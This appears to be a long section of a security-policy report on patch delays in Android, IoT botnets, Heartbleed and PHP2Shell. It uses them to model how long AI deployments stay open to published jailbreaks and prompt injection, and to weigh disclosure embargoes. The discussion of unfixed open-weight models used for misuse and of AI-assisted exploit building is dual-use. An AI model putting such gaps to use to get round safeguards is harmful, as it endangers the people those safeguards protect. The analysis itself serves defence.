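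Since December 2022, American law has let medical device makers get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application. The FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans for AI devices asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new application. A plan might let a company retrain a tumour-detection model on images from a new scanner, provided its accuracy stays above a stated level. A plan would speed up the response to an attack only if the maker had foreseen the kind of fix needed.

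Security patches are easier to release because the FDA generally doesn't require a new 510(k) application for a change that strengthens a device's cybersecurity and has no other effect. A filter that removes hidden instructions from a document could qualify, but new weights that make the model resist those instructions and also change some diagnoses probably would not. The 2022 law also requires makers of connected devices to release patches for critical weaknesses as soon as possible.

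In the earlier example of one fixed parent and five makers, the supplier had its corrected product for clinics ready on 15 September. If the product was a regulated device and the new weights needed a 90-day review, clinics could not have installed it before 14 December. The supplier could protect clinics sooner by releasing a filter as a security patch and submitting the new weights separately. The review is still useful, because without it clinics would rely on a retrained model whose medical errors nobody had checked.

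### When a device gets the fix before a hosted application

A model on somebody's device can get new weights sooner than a hosted one if the operating system or browser supplies it. An email assistant pinned to Claude Opus 4.8 could stay on the same weights for at least 200 days after a better model appeared, if its maker did nothing. On a computer whose owner opens Chrome every morning, the browser would find a corrected Gemini Nano within about a day of its release, without any action by the websites that use the model. Google decides when to replace Gemini Nano's weights, whereas the makers of applications that use hosted models often decide for themselves when to switch.

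Hosted models keep the advantage in filters, because a new filter for an on-device model has to be sent to each device. Google can send it in the background, but an app's maker has to release a new version unless the app fetches its filter from a server. The comparison also counts only the time after an update is released. It leaves out the six months Apple stayed on one model, which iPhone owners could not have shortened by updating promptly.

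## What Android phones and connected devices showed about slow fixes

Shevlane and Dafoe's case for disclosure in computer security depends partly on programmers writing patches within weeks and on those patches then spreading with little effort. Web browsers come fairly close to this. Schoen, writing for Google's Project Zero, followed 75 flaws in three open-source browsers between 2019 and 2021. Chrome's programmers took an average of 5.3 days after a report to publish corrected code and another 24.6 days to release the corrected browser. For WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, the two steps averaged 11.6 and 61.1 days.

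For each of these browsers, one organisation writes the fix and releases the finished product. An Android phone contains code from many organisations, and a fix may have to pass through several of them. Android's supply chain therefore resembles AI's more closely than a browser's does, and researchers have measured delays in Android fixes for more than ten years.

### From the chip maker to the phone's owner

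Arm designs the Mali graphics processors in many Android phones and writes their driver, the program through which the rest of the phone uses the processor. In June 2022, Jann Horn of Project Zero began examining this driver and found five exploitable flaws in three weeks. Horn's colleague Beer (2022) explains that an attacker who could run code inside an app might use such a flaw to take over the whole phone and read its owner's data.

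Arm fixed the flaws in July and August and published the corrected driver. Project Zero waited another 30 days, then made its reports public between late August and mid-September. When Beer wrote about the case in November, all the team's test phones with a Mali processor were still vulnerable, and no phone maker's security bulletin mentioned the flaws. The affected makers included Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google itself. By then the upstream patch gap had lasted about three months, and the reports explaining how the flaws worked had been public for two of them.

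GitHub Security Lab reported another flaw in the same driver, and phones were again slow to get the fix. Arm fixed the flaw on 7 October 2022, but Google's Pixel phones appear to have received the fix only in the January 2023 update.

A fix to the kernel, the core program that controls a phone's hardware, often has further to go. Android's kernel is a modified version of Linux, which is open-source software. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem*, followed fixes along this route, which typically has seven steps for a flaw in Linux:

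1. Linux programmers correct the newest version of the kernel.
2. They copy the correction into older versions that they support for several years.
3. Google adds it to Android's version.
4. A chip maker such as Qualcomm adds it to its general version, then to the version for each chip.
5. The phone maker builds it into an update for each model.
6. A mobile carrier may test and approve the update.
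7. The owner installs it.

The later steps multiply the work. In *50 Shades of Support*, Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) counted about 1,400 Samsung model variants across 97 countries and 109 carriers, and estimated that Samsung has to prepare and test roughly 20,000 variations of each security update.

Phone makers seldom publish the full history of their code, so Zhang and colleagues wrote software that checks a phone's compiled code for patches. It was right in more than 96 per cent of test cases. They applied it to over 600 kernels from more than 20 phone models. After the first public patch, nearly half of the flaws took about 200 days or more to be fixed on the phone, and 10 to 30 per cent took a year or more. Severe flaws were not fixed noticeably faster than moderate ones.

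One reason is that companies further down the chain often didn't know which changes mattered. They can copy a single correction if they recognise it as important, or they can merge everything that has changed upstream. Merging everything brings in corrections that nobody has recognised as important, but it may clash with their own changes.

On 1 February 2018, Linux programmers fixed a flaw that let attackers take full control of a phone, but they did not mark the fix as a security one. Google copied it into Android's kernel five days later, but did not announce the flaw to phone makers in its security bulletin until October 2019, after a warning from Project Zero. Qualcomm never fixed its Android 8 kernel for the chip in Samsung's Galaxy S8. Owners of that phone got the fix when they moved to Android 9, because Samsung happened to build the new system from a kernel that already contained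 it. In 2026, Ollama's developers repeated the Linux programmers' mistake by releasing a security fix without labelling it as one.

### How many phones had known flaws

Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015) published the first large measurement in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*. They collected data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app, and checked each device's Android version against 11 critical flaws that affected phones from every maker. They classed a device as insecure if its version had a known flaw and it had received no update that might have fixed it. From July 2011 to July 2015, an average of 87.7 per cent of devices were insecure. The average device received 1.26 updates a year.

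The 87.7 per cent figure leaves out devices that had received an update whose contents the researchers couldn't determine. If most of those updates contained the fix, the true share was lower. But the volunteers' phones ran newer versions of Android than phones in general, which would make the estimate too low. The figure counts phones that an attacker could have exploited, whether or not anyone did.

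Thomas and colleagues combined three measurements into a score out of ten:

score = 4f + 3u + 6 / (1 + eᵐ)

Here f is the share of devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version available from their maker, and m is the average number of known flaws for which no device yet had a fix. Android as a whole had f = 0.123, u = 0.052 and m = 0.53, which gives a score of 2.87.

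The last term of the score contributes 2.2 of its possible 3 points, while the first two together contribute only 0.65 of their possible 7. For most known flaws, a fix existed on at least some phones, but few phones had all the fixes, so Android's problem in those years was mainly getting existing fixes onto more phones.

A new version of Android took 350 days to reach half of all devices. But once a new version appeared on any phone of a particular model, half the phones of that model had it within 30 days, so owners were not the main cause of the delay. Thomas and colleagues conclude that manufacturers were the main bottleneck.

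### How long phone makers and carriers took

In August 2015 Google began publishing a monthly bulletin of Android flaws and their fixes, which gave researchers a common date from which to measure update delays. In *Deploying Android Security Updates*, Jones, Yen and colleagues compared the bulletins up to December 2019 with almost 2,000 update announcements from the four largest American carriers, covering 274 phone and tablet models. The median update came out 24 days after the matching bulletin.

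They then used traffic from a social network with millions of Android users to see when phones installed the updates. The median delay was another 11 days. Users logged in only about every six days, so some of that delay was probably the time between a phone installing an update and the researchers seeing it.

These medians cover only updates that came out. The average model received about 35 per cent of the monthly updates, and support fell sharply when a model was about three years old. Fixes from a skipped month usually arrive in a later update, so a flaw could stay open much longer than 24 days. Delays also depended on the companies involved. Motorola phones had a median delay of 10 days at T-Mobile and 37 at AT&T.

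Acar and colleagues found that the 24-day delay applied only to phones whose makers promised monthly updates. The delay was 41 days for phones on a quarterly schedule and 63 days for those with two updates a year. Samsung often moves a phone from monthly to quarterly to twice-yearly updates as it ages, then stops updating it. The study covered 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google between 2014 and 2023.

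The delays in these studies differ partly because the researchers started their clocks at different events.

| Study | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | New version of Linux | First version of Android that contains it | 137 days on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | First public patch | Patch present in the phone's kernel | About 200 days or more for nearly half of flaws |
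| Jones and colleagues | Google's bulletin | Release by maker or carrier | Median 24 days |
| Jones and colleagues | Release by maker or carrier | Update seen on the user's phone | Median 11 days |
| Acar and colleagues | Google's bulletin | Release by maker | 24, 41 or 63 days, depending on the support schedule |

A study that measures patch delays from Google's bulletin leaves out the time between the upstream patch and the bulletin. For an open-source kernel, measuring from the upstream patch is a better guide to risk, because a skilled attacker can study the first public patch and work out what was wrong. Similarly, measuring how quickly deployers adopt a new snapshot of an AI model leaves out the time the developer took to produce it.

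When support ends, a phone keeps working but accumulates known flaws. Acar and colleagues checked devices' last Android versions and chips against public lists of flaws. They estimate that the average unsupported device has 76 new known flaws after three months and 382 after two years, about 50 of them critical. Not every flaw can be exploited on every phone, but around 27 per cent allow an attack over a network.

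### What Google changed

Google could not send each fix directly to every phone because other companies controlled most of each phone's software. It therefore tried reforms that would give those companies less to do or bypass them.

The bulletins were one reform. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) explains that phone and chip makers receive a private copy about 30 days before publication, so they can prepare updates while the flaws are still secret.

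Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017, separated the main operating system from the chip makers' code so that a phone maker could update one without reworking the other. Jones and colleagues found that phones with Treble received security updates seven days sooner on average than phones without it, but the average delay was still 19 days.

Project Mainline went further by letting Google replace some parts of the system directly through its Play services, without involving the phone maker or the carrier, starting with Android 10. Acar and colleagues counted 25 such parts. Newer phones, those with kernel version 5.10 or later, must also use a kernel that Google builds, while chip and phone makers supply their drivers as separate modules (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, *The Doom of Device Drivers*, 2025).

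Support periods also grew longer. Google promised seven years of updates for the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung did the same for its Galaxy S24 in 2024. Nobody yet knows how well either company will support a six-year-old phone.

In 2025 Google began using its monthly Android bulletins for high-risk flaws, such as those that attackers are already exploiting, and leaving most others for a large quarterly release. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) for July contained no patches, the first time that had happened in 120 bulletins. According to Android Authority, the August bulletin listed six flaws and the September one listed 119. Many phone makers had never managed monthly updates for their cheaper models, so a quarterly schedule may suit them better.

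The change means that makers now learn of many flaws several months before publication instead of one month. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, object that this gives attackers more time to get details of the flaws. Tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the private bulletin, so a leak is plausible, although Android Authority describes the danger as hypothetical. An AI developer that gave every deployer early warning of a jailbreak would face the same problem.

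### What the reforms achieved

Patching improved on phones that makers still supported. SRLabs (2020), a security research company, used an app to check phones for missing patches and compared about 10,000 versions of phone software from 2018 with about 7,000 from 2019. Official releases from 2019 were missing about half as many patches as those from 2018, and the time makers took to include new patches fell from 44 days to 38.

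Even new phones still lack fixes for some publicly known flaws. Maar and colleagues studied 131 models that seven makers released between October 2022 and December 2024. They checked each model's latest available software for fixes to 21 driver flaws, counting only flaws that were public before that software came out. Of these models, 59.1 per cent had at least one highly critical flaw. They also triggered five of the flaws on a real phone, using drivers taken from 13 models. In December 2024, all the Xiaomi and Asus drivers they tried still had more than one of the five. Samsung had taken up to seven months to fix them.

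The figures of 87.7 per cent and, ten years later, 59.1 per cent aren't directly comparable as shares of insecure phones. Thomas and colleagues tested for flaws in Android as a whole, while Maar and colleagues tested for flaws in particular drivers, which an attacker can exploit only after getting code to run inside an app. The later result still fits the pattern of the reforms, because Google can now update many shared parts itself, but chip makers still write these drivers and phone makers still have to deliver them.

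Xiaomi's phones show how flaws can persist when a maker has little reason to update an old product. If a model's first software contained one of the flaws, later updates usually kept it, and the fix tended to arrive in a newer model that the owner would have to buy.

The reforms have done even less for phones without support. Which?'s *More than one billion Android devices at risk of malware threats* (2020) estimated from Google's figures that two in five Android users might no longer be receiving security updates. The share was about the same six years later, when *Over A Billion Android Phones Now Vulnerable As Google Ends Support* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that 42.1 per cent of devices ran Android 12 or older, for which Google no longer provides patches. *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026) also puts the number of affected phones above one billion.

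These estimates are based on version numbers, not on which patches a phone has. A phone with Android 12 may still get updates to some components through Google Play, while a phone with Android 14 may no longer get any updates from its maker. But new versions do spread slowly. Android Authority's *Android 16 is off to a strong start* (2026) puts Android 16's share at 7.5 per cent in early December 2025, about six months after its release. Ten years of reform shortened the delay for supported phones without noticeably reducing the share of phones that had lost support. The seven-year promises may reduce that share as the phones they cover replace older ones.

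### Mirai and the devices nobody updates

Many phone owners notice when updates stop, but owners of home routers, security cameras and video recorders often never think about the software inside them. Attackers took advantage of this in 2016 with Mirai, a program that turned such devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by a common operator.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed Mirai's history in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. An infected device contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted Telnet, an old remote login method. When one answered, Mirai tried ten combinations of user name and password from a list of 62, most of them factory settings. If one worked, the infected device reported the address to a server, which installed Mirai on the new device, and that device began its own search.

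Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for some months and peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November 2016. Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach.

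Mirai's author had published the source code on 30 September. Other people soon ran their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers. Some operators added new passwords. One version used a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and in late November its attempts to spread knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

Publishing Mirai's code clearly brought in new operators, but it doesn't explain all of the growth. Mirai had already infected hundreds of thousands of devices before the release, and the peak in November depended on a router flaw that the original program didn't use. Antivirus companies and researchers could also study the code, but what they learned did little to help cameras whose owners didn't know they were infected and whose makers couldn't update them.

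An owner could easily remove Mirai by switching the device off and on, because it was stored only in working memory. But the password stayed the same, so another infected machine could soon reinfect the device. On some devices the owner couldn't change the password at all. Infected cameras kept recording normally, while Dyn and the websites that depended on it suffered the damage.

Criminals still build botnets from old devices. In May 2025, American authorities seized the websites of Anyproxy and 5socks and charged four men with running the services. Both sold access to hijacked home routers, which let customers make their traffic look like an ordinary household's. 5socks advertised more than 7,000 such connections. The FBI warned that the attackers were using router models whose makers had stopped issuing updates, and advised owners to replace those routers.

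Authorities can occasionally clean up devices themselves. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the KV botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers and block its return. Most of the routers no longer received updates. The block would last only until a router was restarted.

### Heartbleed: a fast start and a long tail

The case for disclosure is stronger for servers, because professionals run many of them and can install a patch without waiting for a phone maker or carrier. Heartbleed, announced in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used for encryption. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A corrected version was available the day the flaw was announced.

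In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Two days later the share was 11 per cent, and the 100 most visited sites had all installed the patch. Patching then slowed and levelled off after about two weeks. Despite worldwide news coverage, 3 per cent of the popular sites were still vulnerable after nearly two months.

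An average delay would hide this pattern. Most operators who patched did so almost immediately, and the others would not have patched within any reasonable embargo. But some of the rest hadn't heard about the problem or hadn't realised it affected them. When the researchers wrote to operators whose servers were still vulnerable, patching increased by nearly 50 per cent compared with a group they had not yet contacted. Direct warnings might also persuade some makers of derivative models to rebuild them.

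### How AI models compare

The table compares these cases with two kinds of AI deployment.

| | Android phone | Home router or camera | Web server with Heartbleed | Pinned hosted model | Derivative run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act after the upstream fix | Google, chip maker, phone maker, often a carrier, and the owner | Device maker, sometimes an internet provider, and often the owner | Usually a software distributor and the server's operator | The deployer for new weights; only the host for a filter | Every maker in the chain, then the operator |
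| Who pays | Mainly the phone maker, after it has sold the phone | The device maker, if anyone; otherwise the owner, by replacing the device | The operator | The host for a filter; the deployer for a migration | Each maker, who may be a volunteer |
| What happens when support ends | The phone keeps working | The device keeps working | The server keeps working | The model stops when the provider retires it | The model keeps working |
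| Who can force the fix | Google, for some components | An internet provider, for routers it manages | Usually nobody | The host | Nobody |
| How complete the fix is | Usually removes the flaw, but may miss variants | A unique password stops Mirai's method of entry | Removes the flaw, but stolen keys need replacing | Usually makes attacks succeed less often | Usually makes attacks succeed less often, and a rebuild may weaken it |

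Derivative models are like Android kernels in that a company copies an upstream product, changes it, and passes the result to somebody who may change it again. Each company then has to learn of any upstream fix, adapt it and test it. The early Android studies are therefore a reasonable warning of what can happen when many companies each control one step in delivering a fix.

Derivatives are harder to fix than phones in one important way, because a derivative's maker usually has to fine-tune and test the whole model again. A phone maker can often copy a few corrected lines from Linux into its own kernel and leave everything else alone. Even with such small, separate fixes, Android phone makers took months.

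Some on-device models resemble the improved parts of Android instead. Google's background updates to Gemini Nano bypass the phone maker, as Mainline updates do. Apple's system updates are closer to the older arrangement, except that Apple controls every step. A model inside a toy or an abandoned app is more like the cameras that Mirai infected.

Money explains some of these differences. A phone maker is paid once, when it sells the phone, and every later update costs it money. Buyers can't easily tell which phones will stay secure, so a maker that spends more on updates may gain few customers by it. Thomas and colleagues compare this to the "market for lemons", the economist's example of used cars whose faults only the seller knows. The host of an AI model is paid for as long as customers use the model, so it has a steadier reason to maintain its filters. But customers can't easily tell how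 well protected a model is either, because providers rarely publish which safeguards apply to an old snapshot. A volunteer who compressed a model may earn nothing from it.

Software patches are also less complete than Shevlane and Dafoe's account suggests. *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers* (Snyder, 2023) reports on zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. More than a third of the zero-days that Google analysed from 2022 were variants of flaws that makers had already patched, but incompletely. Beer puts the share at about half for the first six months of that year. A jailbreak that works again after slight rewording therefore resembles a familiar software problem, although programmers can usually remove the underlying mistake from ordinary code once they find it.

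Mirai also resembles the misuse of AI models in that both harm third parties. The owner of an infected camera had little reason to act because the victims were other people. But that owner might readily have accepted an automatic update, while someone misusing a model has a reason to refuse one. The history of neglected devices is therefore too optimistic a guide to misuse of downloaded models. It fits prompt injection better, since the people running the model usually want the fix.

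Hosted models differ most from the older cases because one company can shut them off, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5. Nobody could have shut off the 600,000 devices in Mirai's network, which belonged to households and businesses in many countries. Dyn's engineers could only try to block the devices' traffic as it arrived.

A host will hesitate to switch off a model over an attack that causes limited harm, because legitimate users would lose it too. But hosts routinely retire old snapshots, even if no attack appears. Phones with Android 12, by contrast, still work although Google has stopped patching them.

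## How exposure grows when an attack is public and fixes are slow

A published attack can do harm only where it still works, so the danger depends on how many deployments lack the fix on the day of publication and how quickly they get it afterwards. Both differ greatly between a filter on a provider's servers and a model file on thousands of office computers, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much.

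### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a developer releases a fix on day 0, and the attack fails on every deployment that has it. The share of deployments still unfixed t days later is

S(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here f is the share of deployments that never get the fix, and h is the half-life of fixing, the time it takes for half of the others to get it. With f = 0.3 and h = 180 days, 65 per cent of deployments are unfixed on day 180 and 47.5 per cent on day 360. The unfixed share then falls slowly towards 30 per cent.

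Exposure is the area under this curve from the day of publication, a, to the last day counted, b:

exposure = f(b − a) + (1 − f) × (h / ln 2) × (2^(−a/h) − 2^(−b/h))

The result is the average number of days a deployment is open to a published attack. For local copies of an open-weight model with the values above, publishing on day 0 and counting to day 365 gives about 247 days. The copies that nobody ever fixes contribute 0.3 × 365 = 109.5 days, and the rest contribute 137.2 days.

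The table compares these local copies with a service-side fix that has a half-life of one day, and with a pinned snapshot that every deployer keeps until it retires on day 180. The formula doesn't apply to the snapshot, because its unfixed share stays at 1 until retirement and then drops to 0.

| | Assumptions | Published on day 0, counted to day 365 | Published on day 90, counted to day 365 | Published on day 90, counted for a full year |
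|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service-side fix | h = 1, f = 0 | 1.4 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Pinned snapshot | Everyone stays until day 180 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Local copies | h = 180, f = 0.3 | 247 | 166 | 207 |

These inputs are all assumptions. A day is plausible for a filter that a host has already trained, and 180 days is close to the 200 that an application pinned to Claude Opus 4.8 could go without a fix. The values for local copies are guesses, since nobody has measured how quickly people replace a downloaded model after an attack on it becomes public. The 247-day figure would fall to 213 if a tenth of the copies never got the fix, and rise to about 280 if half never did.

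The formula also has fixes arriving from day 0, which is too early for derivatives. In the earlier example of five makers, the product for clinics wasn't ready until day 76. If every local copy had to wait that long before the same gradual fixing began, the exposure would be about 285 days instead of 247.

### What a 90-day wait achieves

For the service-side fix, a 90-day wait is far longer than necessary. After a week, less than one per cent of deployments are unfixed, and publishing then would add about 0.01 exposed days. Waiting the other 83 days protects almost nobody and keeps the attack from people who could use it to test their own defences.

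The pinned snapshot is retired on day 180, so each day a researcher waits to publish before then cuts exposure by one day. Waiting until day 90 halves the exposure. A researcher who looked up the retirement date could wait until day 180 and expose none of the snapshot's users.

Local copies benefit least from a delay in publication. Counted for a full year from publication, a three-month wait reduces their exposure from 247 days to 207, or by 16 per cent. Counting only to day 365 gives 166 days, a drop of a third, but about half of that drop comes from counting three months less. That cutoff suits a hosted model retired on day 365, but nothing ends the danger that day for a file on somebody's computer. A researcher who waited a whole year would still leave 143 exposed days in the following one, and no wait could bring the figure below 110, because the copies that nobody fixes contribute that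 much every year.

Faster fixing would help these users much more than a longer wait. If automatic updates cut the half-life from 180 days to 30, publishing on day 0 would lead to 140 exposed days, 107 fewer than before. The 90-day wait saves 40. (Publication may itself speed up fixing, an effect that economists have tried to measure and that the formula ignores.)

The formula also assumes that fixes work completely, and most fixes to AI models don't. Suppose a new filter reduces an attack's success rate from 60 to 6 per cent. Counting each fixed deployment as one tenth exposed raises the year's total for the service-side fix from 1.4 days to about 38. Nearly all of this exposure comes after every server has the filter, so the host could reduce it much more by improving the filter than by waiting longer to publish.

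### When one unfixed model is enough

Adding up exposed days makes sense for attacks on users. If 10,000 firms run an email assistant that obeys hidden instructions, a fraudster can rob more of them than if 100 do, and each firm that installs the fix removes a possible victim. The harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of unfixed deployments, although a single assistant at a large bank may lead to more harm than hundreds of personal ones.

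In a misuse attack, the attacker needs only one model on which the attack works. If half of the deployers on the pinned snapshot switch to a safer version on day 0, the average exposure falls from 180 days to 90, and their users are safer from hidden instructions. But anyone who wants help with a weapon can still use the old snapshot on day 179.

When companies run their own copies of a model, the last copy can be fixed years after the average one. Suppose 10,000 companies run copies of an open-weight model on servers that outsiders can reach. Assume the half-life is again 180 days, but that this time every company eventually installs the fix, independently of the others. The average copy is fixed after 260 days and the last after about 2,540 days, or seven years. If even one company never installs the fix, its copy stays vulnerable indefinitely.

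This calculation still underestimates exposure because it assumes that attackers only look for servers other people have neglected. Attackers can also download the model before the fix exists and keep a copy that nobody else can fix or retire.

The remaining model has to be capable enough for the job. A small model on an open Ollama server could write a fraudulent email, but it would be much less useful to someone planning a biological attack. This is a reason to treat the most capable open-weight models differently from the many small ones. But a model that can help with a weapon today will be just as able to help in five years, even if newer models are far more capable by then.

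The number of unfixed models also matters somewhat for misuse, because attackers differ in skill and patience. People who would never install a model themselves can use a jailbreak that works in a free chatbot, and some of them will give up when the host blocks it. Crimes that many people commit with little effort, such as simple scams, may therefore become less common as fixes spread, even though determined attackers can still use the models that remain unfixed.

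### How quickly people install fixes

Researchers have measured the equivalents of the half-life and the never-fixed share in ordinary software. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) studied 1,593 flaws in ten popular desktop programs, including browsers and document readers. They used five years of data from 8.4 million computers, collected by the security company Symantec.

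They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here a computer "survives" for as long as it keeps the vulnerable version. The method can include computers that disappeared from the data before anyone patched them, which a simple average of patching times would leave out.

When exploits for a flaw appeared, a median of at most 14 per cent of vulnerable computers already had the patch. Only 28 per cent of the patches reached 95 per cent of vulnerable computers during the study. Patches arrived sooner when the program updated automatically or the computer belonged to a security analyst. The never-fixed share in the formula therefore simplifies something real, though some computers still unpatched when the study ended presumably got the patch later.

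Nappa and colleagues also looked at code that two programs share, much as two products can contain the same AI model. For 80 flaws in shared code, the two programs' makers released their patches a median of 11 days apart and up to 118 days apart. Many people then patched one program and not the other. The researchers demonstrated two attacks that exploit this by opening an old, rarely used version still installed. Owners of Ollama servers may create a similar weakness when they add a new model and keep the old one.

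These were desktop programs from more than a decade ago, and automatic updates have become more common since. But users can patch a document reader in a few clicks, while the maker of a fine-tuned model may have to retrain it.

### How quickly attackers begin

Harm depends on how many attackers exploit a flaw, as well as on exposure. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used Symantec's records of files on 11 million computers to find malicious files that exploited flaws before the public knew of them. It identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

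Both sides of the argument about publishing can cite this study. Secrecy did not protect the victims of those 312 days, who could not defend themselves against a flaw they didn't know about. But most of the attacks came after the announcement, so a day of exposure was usually far more dangerous after publication than before. The 100,000 figure is the largest increase, not a typical one. The researchers may also have missed some early attacks, because they could recognise a malicious file only if somebody had identified it later.

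Attackers also need time to turn what they read into a working attack. If that takes d days, exposure starts d days after publication. With a service-side fix, a one-week delay reduces exposure from 1.4 days to about 0.01, because nearly every server has the filter by then. For local copies, the same delay reduces exposure only from 247 days to 240. If AI removes that week, it takes away most of the protection that fast fixing provides but makes little difference to people whose copies would have stayed unfixed for months anyway.

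Several cases from 2026 suggest that defenders now often have less than a week. MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the online-shop software Magento within hours of its disclosure in March. In April, according to MacDonald's *Reverse-Engineering CVE-2026-41940 (SessionScribe)*, a researcher published a working exploit for cPanel, a program for managing web servers, on the day its maker disclosed the flaw. After a flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, became public in July, exploit tools appeared online within hours and scanning for vulnerable sites started at once, according to the security company Elastic. Singhal (2026) writes in *Inside Our wp2shell Response* that a wave of attacks began within a day, and that the hosting company InstaWP blocked them across all its customers' sites within hours.

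These cases don't show that AI caused the speed, because they are among the year's most notorious flaws and attackers could move quickly before. PHP, the language WordPress is written in, released a fix for another serious flaw on 6 June 2024, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers were exploiting it by 11 June.

More direct evidence comes from *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., August 2026). The security research company Calif used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build the second half of an attack on WordPress in under an hour. This half lets an intruder who can already run code on a site take control of the whole server. Calif estimates that a skilled person would usually need a few weeks to build it. Calif did not time a comparison, but even if the true figure were three days, the reduction would be large.

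### PHP2Shell, October 2026

Two months later, another PHP emergency tested how fast AI-assisted attackers could be. About 70 per cent of websites use PHP. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of private preparation followed so that the largest web hosts could have the fix before its public release on 21 October.

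Defenders responded at different speeds, which is broadly consistent with the formula. On the day of the release, Stewart told WordPress.com customers that their sites were already safe and that they didn't need to do anything (*Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, 2026). *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) reports that the security company began blocking the attack with a filter 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix.

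Owners who ran PHP themselves were slower. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) cites a count by the security company Qualys, in which only 199,000 of roughly 156 million installations (0.13 per cent) had the patch 12 hours after disclosure. Twelve hours is too short a period for estimating a half-life.

Some websites also had no official fix to install, because PHP 8.1 and older versions receive no official release, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found outdated PHP on over 70 per cent of the WordPress sites it could observe. Some hosts may have patched old versions themselves, so this figure isn't an estimate of the share of sites that will never be safe.

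Amazon runs decoy servers to study attackers, and these recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. Amazon doesn't know whether the information leaked or somebody found the flaws independently. Either way, a longer embargo would have given those attackers more time to use the flaws before they became public.

By 28 October, GreyNoise's sensors had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Only two had worked, both from the same address and both that morning, a week after the release. On 23 October, dozens of experts told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, 2026) that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but had deliberately configured the servers to make the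 attack easy, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

AI did not turn a public description of a difficult flaw into a reliable, widely available exploit within a week, despite what one threat analyst described to SC Media UK as "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell".

It may have helped a more selective attacker. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an investigation by the Israeli security company Dream. On 25 October, four days after the release, an attacker with suspected links to China used a privately written exploit to combine the PHP flaws with one in the Linux kernel and took full control of 25 servers in four countries. (*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the total at 24.) Three of the servers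 belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and thought the style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested AI use.

The targets were firewalls, devices that companies buy to protect their networks, with PHP built in. The attacker started from a list of about 19,000, got version details from about 5,000 and narrowed these to 240 that ran PHP 8.0.30, one of the old versions with no official fix, before attacking. Owners could not install the standard patch and had to depend on the firewall's maker, as owners of a product with an AI model inside it would. These firewalls would be a tiny share of any count of exposed installations, which would include millions of websites, but they let the attacker into a government network.

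The fix was incomplete. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that could lead to the same result, so server owners who had patched in October had to patch again. In the formula, a discovery like this raises S back towards 1, as a reworded jailbreak can.

The mass attack that many people feared had still not happened by the end of October. As late as 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker credits the private distribution of patches, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. A third reason is that the people with the best exploits kept them private. The security analyst Sanabria said that two companies, Calif and Trail of Bits, had working exploits they had not released. Nobody can tell from a single case how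 much each of these reasons contributed.

An AI jailbreak can lack all three protections. If a researcher publishes the full prompt, attackers have nothing to build, and d is close to zero for anyone using the same model. Attackers using a different model may have to adapt the prompt, as the low success rate of attacks developed on Qwen and replayed on Llama suggests, but AI can speed up that kind of work. Downloaded models may also lack a group of large hosts that could protect most users before the announcement.

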